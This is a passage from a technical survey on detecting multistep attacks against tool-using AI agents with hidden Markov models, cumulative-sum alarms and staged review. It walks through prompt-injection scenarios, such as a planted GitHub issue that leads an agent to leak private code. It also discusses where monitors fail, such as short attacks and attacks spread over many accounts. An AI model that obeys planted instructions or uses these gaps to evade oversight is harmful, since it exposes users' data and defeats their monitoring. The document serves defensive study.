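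Without labels, analysts use Baum-Welch training, which searches for the values of π, A and B that make the recorded sequences most probable. It starts from a guess and runs the forward and backward passes to find the probability of each state at each call. It then treats these probabilities as fractional counts. In the example, the read at call 3 would count as 0.50 of an ordinary read, 0.27 of a reconnaissance read and 0.23 of an exfiltration read. It computes new values of π, A and B from these counts and repeats the procedure until the probability of the data stops rising.

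Baum-Welch needs many sequences. One round of training on the five-call trace alone would cut the probability of a read during ordinary work from 0.7 to 0.19, because the trace contains only one read. The method can also settle on different answers from different starting guesses, and it doesn't assign meanings to the states. It might split developers' work into "searching" and "editing" because this split explains the calls best, and leave attacks spread over both. Someone has to check what each state corresponds to, which takes at least some labelled attacks.

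### From intrusion alerts to recurrent networks

HMMs first attracted researchers who study intrusion alerts, the warnings that a network's detection system raises about single events. Navarro, Deruyver and Parrend (2018) collected 181 publications on 119 methods in *A Systematic Survey on Multi-step Attack Detection* and credited Ourston and colleagues as probably the first to detect multistep attacks with HMMs. Ourston's group sorted alerts into categories that matched the usual steps of an attack and linked alerts that shared network addresses. In 2004 another team trained HMMs only on normal activity in an operating system's audit records and flagged sequences that fitted the models badly. Such a detector needs no labelled attacks, but it can only flag a sequence as unusual and can't identify the attack stage.

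Besides missing and misordered records, the survey lists difficulties that also apply to tool calls: attackers need not follow a fixed order, and days or months can pass between stages. There were also few standard datasets, and much of the data that researchers used was not public.

In *Real-Time Multistep Attack Prediction Based on Hidden Markov Models*, Holgado, Villagra and Vazquez (2020) reduced the many types of alert to a manageable set of observations by grouping entries in CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, into clusters and matching each alert to a cluster. They trained their model both with and without labelled data, and used the Viterbi and forward-backward algorithms to track an attack in progress and predict its next steps. They also factored the number of alerts a phase normally produces into the final attack probability.

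They validated the system in a simulated distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic. Narayan and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing that HMMs reliably predict the stages of advanced persistent threats, intrusions in which an attacker stays in one victim's network for a long time. A simulated flooding attack is a different and narrower problem.

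Tijjani and colleagues study persistent threats. In their system, a convolutional neural network extracts features from each alert, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one alert to the next, turns the features into observations for an HMM. The HMM uses these observations to track the attack's stage, with five possible states: entry, communication with the attacker's server, privilege escalation, data discovery and exfiltration.

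The researchers generated 126,948 synthetic alerts of 14 types, some of them random noise and the rest arranged into full or partial attacks. They report stage accuracy of at least 98.8 percent. They also tested how well the system predicts the next alert in a campaign, and compared it with the published results of an earlier HMM without neural networks.

| Alerts seen so far | Recurrent HMM | Earlier HMM |
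|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 70% | 43.6% |
| 3 | nearly 88% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 98–100% | 93.3% |
| 5 or more | 98–100% | 100% |

The advantage is large when there is little evidence and disappears when there is more. But the figures for the earlier model come from its own publication, so the two models may have been tested on different alerts. The synthetic data also makes the task easier than it looks, because the attack sequences follow rules about which alerts belong together. A model that learns those rules will score well whether or not real attackers follow them.

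Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The share of alerts related to attacks is 40 percent in one passage and 63 percent (80,000 of 126,948) in another. The table of correct and incorrect predictions lists over 57,000 correct predictions for a single stage, but the test set is 15 percent of the data, or about 19,000 alerts. The table presumably includes training data or counts something other than alerts.

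The experiments give little support for the treatment of missing alerts, which the paper presents as a main contribution. They shorten the alert history to between one and six observations, but they don't remove alerts from the middle of a sequence and measure the loss. The printed algorithm is also questionable. For each missing alert, it tries several gap lengths and keeps whichever gives the highest score, so the score is no longer the probability of any one path. In another test, decoding the same five events six times gave slightly different stage histories, partly because of random starting values. An investigator who wanted to use such a history as evidence would first have to hold those values constant.

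A more basic difference between alerts and tool calls is that a detection system issues alerts only for activity it flags as suspicious, so most ordinary activity is removed before the HMM begins. A log of tool calls contains everything an agent does, and most of it is harmless. A model for tool calls therefore needs a way to represent harmless work.

### ChainWatch

In ChainWatch, Narayan and colleagues adapt the method of Holgado and colleagues to agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. They start from the Promptware Kill Chain, a 2026 analysis by Brodt, Feldman and Nassi of attacks that work through an AI system's prompts. According to Narayan and colleagues, Brodt, Feldman and Nassi found that 21 of 36 documented attacks on AI agents passed through four or more stages. ChainWatch adds two stages before the injection of malicious instructions, for a total of six.

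| Stage | Signs in the tool calls |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Requests for the list of tools, few arguments, quick trials of several tools |
| 2. Trust building | Harmless patterns, low sensitivity, no calls across servers |
| 3. Injection | Instructions or markup tags in a tool's output, mismatch with its description |
| 4. Escalation | Moves from reading to writing, rising sensitivity, data passed between calls |
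| 5. Lateral movement | Calls across servers, edits to tool settings, launch of other agents |
| 6. Exfiltration | A read followed by a network call, messages that carry data |

ChainWatch is a three-layer design that has not yet been tested. The first layer describes each call in numbers, the second uses an HMM to assign the call a stage, and the third applies a set of rules to detect suspicious patterns in the stages. The feature values in the paper's examples are illustrative, and the transition probabilities are left to be estimated later.

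Twenty numbers describe each call. Five mark the type of action (read, write, execute, network or configure) and one scores how sensitive the arguments are. Four describe how data moves, such as whether the call crosses servers or carries content from an earlier result. Three concern timing, and the last seven describe the tool's output, including any signs of planted instructions and any change in the tool's definition.

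Most of these features require the content of calls and results. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) supports using content, arguing that attacks through this protocol mainly change what the calls contain and leave their outward structure intact. But an organisation that logs only metadata, as Elastic did, could not compute most of the 20 numbers.

With 20 numbers per call, the emission matrix of the small example no longer works, and each stage needs a joint probability distribution over all 20. Narayan and colleagues don't specify one. A common choice, the multivariate normal distribution, needs 20 means and 210 variances and covariances per stage, or 1,380 values for six stages. It also fits the data poorly, since many features are yes-or-no flags and the values for the five action types always add up to one.

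The rules look at the ten most recent calls. The authors chose ten because documented attacks take four to seven calls. There are five rules:

- R1: reconnaissance leads directly to access to sensitive data.
- R2: sensitive data moves while the session uses two or more servers.
- R3: a read at a late stage precedes, by at most five steps, a network call that carries the data.
- R4: the stage jumps by two or more positions.
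- R5: the agent changes a configuration at stage 4 or later.

R3 and R5 block the pending call, and the other three send a warning to a human.

One of the five scenarios shows how the parts should work together. An attacker plants instructions in a public issue, a kind of bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer's agent reads the issue and copies private code into a public pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code. The agent makes four calls:

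1. It lists the repositories. The authors assign stage 1.
2. It reads the issue. The output contains instructions, so the call gets stage 3.
3. It reads a file in the private repository, at stage 4.
4. It creates the public pull request with the file's contents, at stage 6.

R3 fires at the fourth call because a network call is about to send out what the third call read. ChainWatch would block the pull request before the code became public. As worded, R4 should also have raised a warning two calls earlier, at the jump from stage 1 to stage 3, but the paper doesn't list one.

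The stages in this scenario were assigned by hand because the model has no transition or emission probabilities yet with which to compute them. The exercise therefore checks only whether the rules fire when the stages are correct. Even with correct stages, the other scenarios don't always match the rules. In a bank-fraud scenario, R3 fires although the late-stage call before the transfer was a write, not a read. In another, about a hijacked messaging tool, R4 leads to a critical alert although the design gives it only a warning.

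A more serious problem is that ChainWatch has no state for ordinary work. The probabilities of an HMM's states add up to one, so the model must assign every call in a harmless session to one of the six attack stages. Most would presumably be assigned to trust building, whose signs are those of normal use. A developer who then writes to a sensitive file may appear to jump from stage 2 to stage 4 and trigger R4. *DeepFaith* (2026), a system for reporting on persistent threats, avoids this by giving its model a no-attack state alongside six attack stages.

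The same gap affects R3. Narayan and colleagues write that their five patterns do not appear in benign workflows, but they examine no benign sessions. The engineer who reads a configuration file and emails a colleague a summary would probably trigger R3, as a thief would, and ChainWatch would block the email. They acknowledge a risk of false alarms only for R2, since many companies' normal tasks involve several services.

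The ten-call window also suits short demonstrations better than long operations. In sessions as long as the two that Cisco Talos recovered, related steps may be hundreds of calls apart. The HMM does not need a window because the forward recursion carries forward evidence from earlier calls, but the rules use only the stages in the last ten calls.

### What a test would need

Testing the stage model in ChainWatch would require complete sessions in which experts have labelled every call with its stage. The test would also need harmless sessions, including ones that resemble attacks, such as the engineer's. Narayan and colleagues say that no existing benchmark contains sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack, and they plan to start with MCP-SafetyBench.

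A useful test would probably need thousands of attacks, most of them synthetic, because the documented attacks provide too little data. If experts labelled all 36 documented attacks from the Promptware Kill Chain analysis and each contained seven calls, there would be 216 transitions, an average of six for each of the 36 entries in the transition matrix. The much larger emission distributions would have to be estimated from 252 calls.

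AgentDrift now provides a dataset of that size, with 12,536 synthetic traces in five domains, including 5,536 attacked traces and 1,500 harmless ones that look suspicious. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) scores it with one label per trace, attacked or not. These labels are enough to test whether an alarm is right, but an HMM's stages need a label for each call.

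Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, shows how a program can produce part of those labels. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted-instruction attacks, he marks a call as malicious if the planted task uses that function, the call comes after the planted text, and the agent doesn't make the identical call when it does the same job without an attack. The rule marks at least one call in 98.3 percent of successful attacks. It needs a clean run of every task for comparison, which real logs don't include, and it doesn't identify which attack stage a malicious call belongs to.

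AgentDojo's runs also last only three to five calls, too short to model behaviour over time. Shavit joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls and tested behavioural detectors, which compare a session's tool frequencies, arguments and timing with normal behaviour. When an attacker had hijacked one or two tasks in a session, these detectors had a recall of only 7 to 12 percent at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Checking each call against a plan based on the user's request raised recall to 76 percent. The behavioural detectors used some of the same evidence as ChainWatch, so their low recall suggests that tool types and timing may reveal little about an attack, although the detectors were not HMMs and did not model stages.

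A fair test should also use tools and tasks that were not in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift and ran them on AgentDojo, where none ranked attacked traces above harmless ones better than chance. An HMM whose observations are tool names would have difficulty with new tools, since B has no column for a tool that never occurred in training. ChainWatch's broad action types would reduce this problem.

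### The nearest tests on agent traces

None of the eleven evaluations of agent-trace detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited uses an HMM. Their search ran to September 2026 but was not systematic, so they may have missed one that does. Several other projects use related models. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reconstructs the states of an agent's work from its traces and uses them to predict task failure. It reports that agents use only 6 to 42 types of action, which should make a transition matrix easier to estimate. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026) treats an attacker's intent as hidden, as an HMM would, but uses a language model to update the belief about it.

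*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) comes closest to testing stage tracking. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and collected 357 traces averaging 8.3 steps. After each step, fixed rules and occasionally a language model recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. These three facts determined one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. The levels form a Markov chain, but not a hidden one, because the monitor can compute the current level directly from the steps.

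The researchers used 285 training traces to estimate how likely each level was to lead to a violation within a given number of steps. On the other 72 traces, their monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe traces. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 of the 38 violations and wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 safe traces.

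Predictions of the next level were correct 75.3 percent of the time when based only on the current level, and 83.6 percent when they also used the two levels before it. So the next level depends partly on earlier levels, which a simple Markov chain ignores. However, a monitor that also took one earlier level into account detected exactly as many violations as one that used only the current level.

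These results provide less evidence about attacks than they appear to. The tasks had no attacker, and the violations arose as the agent carried out ordinary requests. The same rules also defined both the risk levels and the violations.

The type of task explains most of the monitor's success. All 100 traces of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but only 6 of the 157 traces from system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every trace outside system administration and debugging, without examining its steps, would catch 180 of the 186 violations in the full collection (97 percent) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces (12 percent). On its test traces, the monitor caught 95 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 12 percent of safe traces. An HMM for tool calls would have to beat such a rule before anyone could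 credit its performance to the stages it infers.

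## Deciding when a sequence warrants an alarm

A stage model produces a score that can rise or fall with each call, and someone has to decide how high it must go before a person examines the session or software stops it. Statisticians call this problem change detection. Observations start out following one distribution, here ordinary work, and may switch at an unknown moment to another, here an attack. The aim is to detect the switch quickly with few false alarms.

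### The evidence in one call

The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly a call favours an attack model over an ordinary-work model:

ℓ(o) = ln [f₁(o) / f₀(o)],

where f₁(o) is the probability of call o under the attack model and f₀(o) its probability under the ordinary-work model. The unit is the nat, the natural-log counterpart of the bit. The table below takes its ordinary-work probabilities from the small HMM. Its attack probabilities are the average of that model's reconnaissance and exfiltration states.

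| Call | Ordinary work | Attack | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.56 |
| Read | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Send | 0.10 | 0.35 | +1.25 |

If calls are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its calls. The ratios therefore multiply, and their logarithms add. For the sequence list, list, read, send, send, the log ratios sum to about 2.8 nats, so the sequence is about 16 times as probable under the attack model as under the ordinary one.

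During an attack, the average call adds 0.35 × 0.56 − 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 1.25 ≈ 0.38 nats to the total. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, between the two models. During ordinary work, the average call subtracts 0.36 nats. The total therefore drifts down until an attack begins and then drifts up.

### The cumulative-sum rule

A plain running total has a flaw: a long harmless history counts in an attacker's favour. Forty file reads would bring the total to −34, and an attack that added 0.38 nats per call would need about 89 calls just to return it to zero. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, removes this credit:

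Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓ(oₜ)), with S₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. The rule follows from not knowing when the attack began. For each possible starting call, the analyst could add up the evidence from there to the present and keep the largest total. That largest total equals Sₜ, with zero standing for "no attack yet", so one stored number replaces all the separate sums. After forty reads S is zero, and the five calls then take it to 0.56, 1.12, 0.27, 1.52 and 2.78.

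The threshold sets the trade-off between speed and false alarms. According to Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a threshold of h = ln(1/α) limits false alarms to a rate of α per ordinary observation, and the average delay is then roughly

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D.

This approximation improves as α gets smaller, and in the limit no other rule with the same false-alarm rate is faster. Suppose each recorded call of an attack adds 0.2 nats of evidence on average. If the organisation accepts one false alarm per million ordinary calls, h is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, and detection takes about 13.8 / 0.2 = 69 recorded calls. If half of all calls go unrecorded at random, detection takes about 138 actual calls.

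| Ordinary calls per false alarm | Threshold | Delay, all calls recorded | Delay, half recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 35 calls | 69 calls |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 46 calls | 92 calls |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 69 calls | 138 calls |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays the alarm by only 11.5 recorded calls, which matters little if the attack is long. The agent whose two long sessions Talos recovered took more than 4,200 actions, so an alarm after 69 calls would have been early. But the documented attacks behind ChainWatch took four to seven calls. Reaching 13.8 nats within seven calls would require almost 2 nats from each, meaning that each call was typically about seven times as probable in an attack as in ordinary work, and few individual tool calls are.

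The alternative is to judge each call by itself, as in a Shewhart chart. This gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but it ignores all earlier evidence. In the example, it would have to flag every send, and sends make up a tenth of ordinary calls.

CUSUM's guarantee depends on using true likelihood ratios. *SafeDream* (2026), a detector for attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards over several turns, applies the same recursion to a risk score. It converts the score to log-odds and subtracts the average value for harmless conversations. The average step in a harmless conversation is then zero instead of negative, so the total tends to wander upwards. If the steps are independent, the time to a false alarm grows only with the square of the threshold, instead of exponentially as it does with true likelihood ratios. This may matter little in a short conversation,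 but a detector monitoring an agent session of several thousand calls would need to subtract more at each step.

### When calls depend on one another

Real tool calls are not independent. An agent that lists one folder often lists the next, and an agent that has just sent a file may send another. The remedy is to compare how well each model predicted the call, given everything before it:

Yₜ = ln [P₁(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) / P₀(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)].

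Yₜ replaces ℓ(oₜ) in the cumulative sum. With an HMM, the forward recursion computes these probabilities at each step. The delay becomes ln(1/α) / I, where I is the long-run average of Yₜ during an attack.

In the five-call example, suppose an attack starts in reconnaissance and moves between the two attack states as in the small HMM, without returning to ordinary work. The first send contributes 1.03 nats and the second 1.50, because the first send makes it more likely that the session has reached exfiltration. The independent model assigns 1.25 nats to each send.

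Ignoring dependence between calls can produce false alarms far more often than the threshold is meant to allow. Under the independent model, 25 listings in a row add 14 nats, so an agent that tidied up 25 folders would set off an alarm meant to occur once in a million calls. If the model of ordinary work accounted for listings coming in runs, the later ones would add little evidence.

CUSUM is also asymptotically optimal for HMMs, according to a 2003 proof by Fuh cited in *Asymptotic operating characteristics of an optimal change point detection*. These proofs assume that the analyst knows both models. In *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, Cooper and Meyn (2024) treat the more realistic case in which the analyst must pick a simpler score from a limited set. They choose the score that minimises the average of the delay after late alarms plus a weighted penalty for premature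 ones. The ordinary-work model can also go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift in a deployed system can come from the language model or its tools as well as from the prompts, so a software update might raise the score without any misuse.

Most applications of CUSUM to agents have been in reliability work. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses it to detect when tool-using agents begin to malfunction. This is easier than detecting misuse in one respect, because no one is trying to make a malfunction look normal.

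### Twenty attacks in a million sessions

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Axelsson's classic paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day, only 20 of which are part of an attack (two intrusions affecting ten records each).

Apply the same proportion to agent sessions. If 20 of a million sessions are malicious, a detector with 90 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent gives

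- true alarms: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- false alarms: 999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000.

Its precision is 18 / 5,018, or about 0.4 percent. The general formula, with base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f, is

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

For half the alarms to be true, there must be only 18 false alarms, which requires a false-positive rate of f = 18 / 999,980, or about 0.0018 percent. The detector's actual rate is nearly 280 times higher. Better recall hardly helps, because catching all 20 attacks would add two true alarms and leave the 5,000 false ones.

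Even one false alarm for every true one may be too many. Axelsson cited research on operators in plants such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would have lost faith in a warning system at that rate. He found that several published detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high to meet his requirement. A hidden Markov model trained on the system calls of Unix programs was one of the few that came close to meeting it, though he cautioned that this result depended on one way of selecting data.

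Showing that a detector meets such a standard requires a large test. If a test of n harmless sessions produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Establishing a rate below 0.0018 percent would therefore take roughly 170,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

The unit of analysis also matters, as Axelsson acknowledged. If the million sessions average 40 calls, they contain 40 million calls, and a cumulative-sum threshold of 13.8 would allow up to about 40 false alarms. But at 0.2 nats per call, a 40-call attack yields 8 nats on average, so most attacks would end before reaching the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 8 would allow up to 13,400 false alarms.

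### Staged review

The most common response is to review flagged sessions more closely. Suppose a slower reviewer examines the 5,018 flagged sessions, recognises 90 percent of the attacks and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless sessions. About 16 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, so precision rises from 0.4 percent to about 24 percent. Recall falls from 90 percent to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) because both stages must catch an attack.

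This arithmetic holds only if the stages err independently. *Agentic Security* (2026) models a lightweight scorer followed by a judge and finds much less benefit when their errors are correlated. If the screen flagged an engineer for emailing a summary of a configuration file, a reviewer who sees only the same calls may well agree, whereas asking the engineer's manager would give the reviewer new evidence.

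Review also takes time. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), an AI agent that investigated possibly compromised accounts took an average of 175 seconds per review, most of it spent waiting for its tools. At that speed, 5,018 reviews would take 244 hours of machine time.

A company that runs its own model can run the first stage with almost no extra compute by using a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe takes several orders of magnitude less compute than even a small separate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) combines a probe with a language model and two thresholds, and the extra compute depends on the share of cases that fall between the thresholds.

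A badly designed cascade can perform worse than its second stage alone. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 216 synthetic traces of programming agents, half of which contained a violation such as data theft. In its cascade, text-matching rules made the final decision on every step they classified confidently, as harmful or harmless, and passed only uncertain steps to a language model. The language model therefore could not correct the rules' confident mistakes. The cascade caught 76 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 44 percent of the clean traces, while the language model alone caught 95 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent.

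*HydroJEV* (2026), a system that separates cyberattacks from faults in water networks, lets its fast screen close a case only if the screen judges it harmless. The screen therefore cannot make a final accusation, but any attack it wrongly clears is still missed. A stricter version lets the screen close a case only if a second classifier also judges it harmless, which sends more cases to the slow reviewer.

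### Pooling evidence over an account

When a detector wrongly flags one benign session in 200, several flags on one account are less likely to be chance than a single flag. Suppose the million sessions come from 50,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and two of those accounts each run ten malicious sessions. The investigator reviews an account only after three of its sessions are flagged. If errors are independent, an ordinary account has about a 0.013 percent chance of reaching three flags, so there are about seven false alarms. Both malicious accounts almost certainly reach three. This raises the detector's precision from 0.4 percent on single sessions to about 23 percent on accounts.

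Waiting for three suspicious sessions from one account delays the alarm, because the attacker completes at least two before anyone looks. Sessions from the same account are also probably not independent. A hired security tester may trigger the detector every working day, and pooling those sessions would produce what looks like overwhelming evidence of misuse. Pooling also fails against an attacker who uses many accounts, as the GTG-1002 operators did. If the 20 malicious sessions came from 20 accounts, no account would reach three.

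*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar compromise for ordinary intrusion detection. Its waiting-time policies are an alternative to acting on every signal, which wastes effort on false alarms, and to ignoring all signals.

### Costs that differ by action

A single threshold for all calls treats a folder listing like a bank transfer. If wrongly interrupting a call costs C_F and letting a malicious one through costs C_M, interrupting is worthwhile when the probability p of an attack satisfies

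p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Suppose an interruption costs 10 dollars of a worker's time. If a malicious upload would cause 100,000 dollars of damage, the organisation should stop any upload with more than a 0.01 percent chance of being malicious. If a malicious listing would cause 20 dollars of damage, the organisation should stop a listing only when that chance exceeds one third. But near the upload threshold, about 9,999 of every 10,000 interrupted uploads are harmless. The organisation also has to estimate the damage in advance. Employees who are constantly interrupted will look for ways around the interruptions, and the formula leaves out the resulting harm unless someone adds it to C_F.

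*Parallax* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions before they run, provides a small test of checking different types of action differently. When it applied a fast classifier to every type, it blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. In 14 of these cases, the classifier had mistaken actions such as writing files and sending email for planted instructions. When the system sent these types straight to a slower evaluator instead, it blocked none of the 50. This is a clear improvement, but zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of blocking legitimate actions of nearly 6 percent, and the slower evaluator now has to examine every action of those types.

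Some organisations vary their response by customer. The system in *Business Compromise Detection* acts automatically on most accounts but leaves the decision to a human reviewer for some managed accounts, where a mistake would do the most damage to a real business.

### Blocking only before irreversible steps

An organisation can let most of a session run and check only the irreversible calls, such as sending data outside the organisation or deleting a database. Suppose the million sessions contain 40 million calls and 1 percent of them are irreversible. A check that wrongly stops 0.5 percent of harmless calls would interrupt work 200,000 times if it ran on every call, but 2,000 times if it ran only on the irreversible ones. Waiting for an irreversible call also lets the check use evidence from all the earlier calls in the session.

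The drawback is that every action before the check goes ahead, so the organisation has to identify correctly which actions are irreversible, and that depends on who directs the agent. If planted text has hijacked an employee's agent, reading a password does limited harm until the agent sends it out, so blocking the send may be enough. If the account holder is the attacker, they have the password as soon as the agent returns the result of the read.

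### Alarms before and after the harm

Recall counts late alarms the same as early ones. Two detectors that each flag 18 of 20 thefts have the same recall, even if one fires before the data leaves and the other fires the next morning. For example, with a delay of 69 calls, the cumulative-sum rule would eventually flag an attack that steals data at call 50 and continues to call 100, but typically about 19 calls too late to prevent the theft.

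Felicia and colleagues measure timing with an early intervention rate, the share of detected violations that are first flagged when they occur or within the next three steps. Their text-matching rules had a recall of 86 percent but an early intervention rate of only 23 percent, about the same as random timing (24 percent). On average, the rules fired five steps before the agent had done anything wrong. The language model's early intervention rate was 89 percent. The three-step allowance is generous, though, because even an alarm on the next call comes too late if the violation is a single call that sends out a database.

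Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, set a stricter limit. Their harm window runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one of their synthetic traces, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and mails the stolen data out at message 68. A first flag between those points counts as timed, one before message 25 as early and one after message 68 as late. Recall then splits into

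recall = early + timed + late.

One study tested monitors on harmful requests that a user had split into innocuous parts, allowing a false-positive rate of up to 10 percent. Most monitors flagged 78 to 96 percent of the harmful traces, but only 14 to 50 percent had their first flag inside the window counted as timely. Nearly all the other first flags came before it. The window boundaries are uncertain because language models labelled where each window starts, and two of them agreed on the exact message in only 27 of 40 cases. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the share of timely first flags by about 12 percentage points on average for one of the models.

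How bad an early flag is depends on what it triggers. Many of the early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected fell on preparatory steps, so some monitors may have detected a plan before the agent acted on it. That would be a good reason for a human to watch the session but a weaker reason to block it, because the user may not have done anything harmful yet.

An alarm raised after data has been stolen still lets a provider close accounts and warn victims. In a campaign against many targets, it may also come early enough to protect the remaining ones. Recall alone does not measure how many targets an alarm came in time to protect.

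## Separating activities mixed in one log

A company may run a dozen agents under one service account, and a single proxy may relay the calls of every agent in an office. Stage models and alarm rules assume that one activity produced the log, so when a log mixes several, an investigator has to assign each event to its source before reading any sequence. This step is called process attribution.

Suppose two agents share an account whose log contains five calls:

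| Call | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | List the deployment folder |
| 2 | List the reports folder |
| 3 | Read deploy.yaml, which contains a password |
| 4 | Send a message to an outside address |
| 5 | Send a message to a colleague |

In the harmless version, an engineer's agent made calls 1, 3 and 5 to explain a service to a colleague, and a reporting agent made calls 2 and 4 to send a client the monthly figures. Someone who read the log as a single trace would see a search, a read of a password file and a message sent outside the company. The small HMM used earlier gives the full sequence (list, list, read, send, send) a 52.5 percent chance of ending in an attack state. Applied to each agent's calls separately, it gives 9.5 percent for the engineer's agent and 12.4 percent for the reporting agent.

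With the same numbers, a wrong assignment can hide an attack. If an intruder with the account's credentials made all five calls, an investigator who knew the agents' usual work might still divide the calls between the two agents. The model would then output 9.5 and 12.4 percent instead of the correct 52.5 percent.

Checking every possible assignment of calls to activities soon becomes infeasible. There are 16 ways to divide five calls between at most two activities, and about 550 billion ways to divide forty. A practical method therefore needs other evidence to narrow the choice, such as network addresses, known patterns of behaviour, timing or the movement of data.

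### Running hidden Markov models in parallel

Shawly, Elghariani and colleagues (2018) studied streams of intrusion alerts from several simultaneous attacks in *Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models*. They trained one hidden Markov model for each known type of attack and compared two ways of feeding the models a mixed stream.

In the simpler design, every model processes every alert. Each model has an extra observation type for unrelated alerts, which only its first state can produce, and a small probability of returning to that state from any other. An alert from a different attack therefore tends to send the model back to its first state.

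The other design splits the stream before the models process it. It groups two alerts if they share a source or destination address, or if the target of the earlier alert is the source of the later one, as when an intruder attacks from a machine they have just compromised. Every model scores every group with the forward algorithm. The Viterbi algorithm then reconstructs the stages of the group that fits each model best, so the output is a separate stage history for each attack.

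The test used DARPA2000, a public dataset with two five-stage flooding attacks that produced 3,500 and 2,000 alerts. The attacks had happened at different times, so the researchers altered timestamps and addresses to interleave them in four increasingly mixed scenarios. In the most mixed one, the simpler design assigned the wrong stage to 77 percent of alerts and detected only one of the five stages of each attack. It also showed the slower attack as further along, which could lead defenders to respond to the wrong one first. The design that split the stream had an error rate of 22 percent. It detected all five stages of one attack and four or five stages of the other, depending on how many alerts it processed at a time.

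In this comparison, Shawly and colleagues assumed that the splitting step makes no mistakes, and they had given the second attack's victims new addresses, which made the split easier. The 22 percent is therefore a best case. The error rate is also a doubtful measure, because adding random false alerts made the simpler design score better in the most mixed scenario. The researchers think the likely reason is that most alerts in the data belong to stage one, and the false alerts kept the model at that stage.

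Addresses are less useful in agent logs, since all the calls from one host may come from the same address. A session identifier could replace the address, but if every call carried a reliable one, the investigator would hardly need a method for separating sessions.

### Keeping several explanations open

A program can consider several ways of assigning events to activities and use later events to choose between them, instead of splitting the stream first. Cybenko and Berk built software that does this, which they describe in *Process Query Systems* (2007). The software takes a stream of events and a library of process models. Each model lists a process's states, the allowed moves between them and the events each state can produce. A track is a series of events that fits one process. A hypothesis is a set of tracks that together include every event exactly once.

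The worked example has two processes. Process M produces event g in its first state and x in its second. Process N produces j or k in its first state and x in its second, and it cannot return from the second state to the first. The program receives the events g, k, x, x, j.

| Events so far | Possible hypotheses |
|---|---|
| g | 1 |
| g, k | 1 |
| g, k, x | 2 |
| g, k, x, x | 4 |
| g, k, x, x, j | 1 |

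Each x could come from either process, so the two x's leave four hypotheses. The final j must come from N's first state, so N never left that state and both x's belong to M. If all four hypotheses seemed equally likely after the fourth event, an investigator who chose one then would have had a 75% chance of being wrong.

Twenty ambiguous events in a row could produce more than a million hypotheses, so the software scores them and keeps only the best. If the models are HMMs, the score can be the likelihood of the tracks. But this pruning can discard the correct hypothesis. If the software had kept only two of the four hypotheses after the second x, it might have dropped the correct one before j arrived.

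Cybenko and Berk ran the system on a network of more than 1,000 machines. They report that in government tests it reduced the data by a factor of more than 200. That would leave administrators much less to read, but the paper gives no recall or false-positive rate, so we don't know how many attacks the system missed.

Plan recognition also compares explanations, but it starts from what someone might have been trying to do. *Knowledge Engineering for Planning-Based Hypothesis Generation* (Sohrabi, Udrea and Riabov, 2014) describes a method that uses planning software to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total penalty that could have produced the observations. The sequence may include actions that left no record, which lets the method bridge gaps in a log. It may also leave an observation unexplained, but this adds a large penalty. Harmful actions carry larger penalties than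 harmless ones, so the method favors an innocent explanation unless the evidence counts against it.

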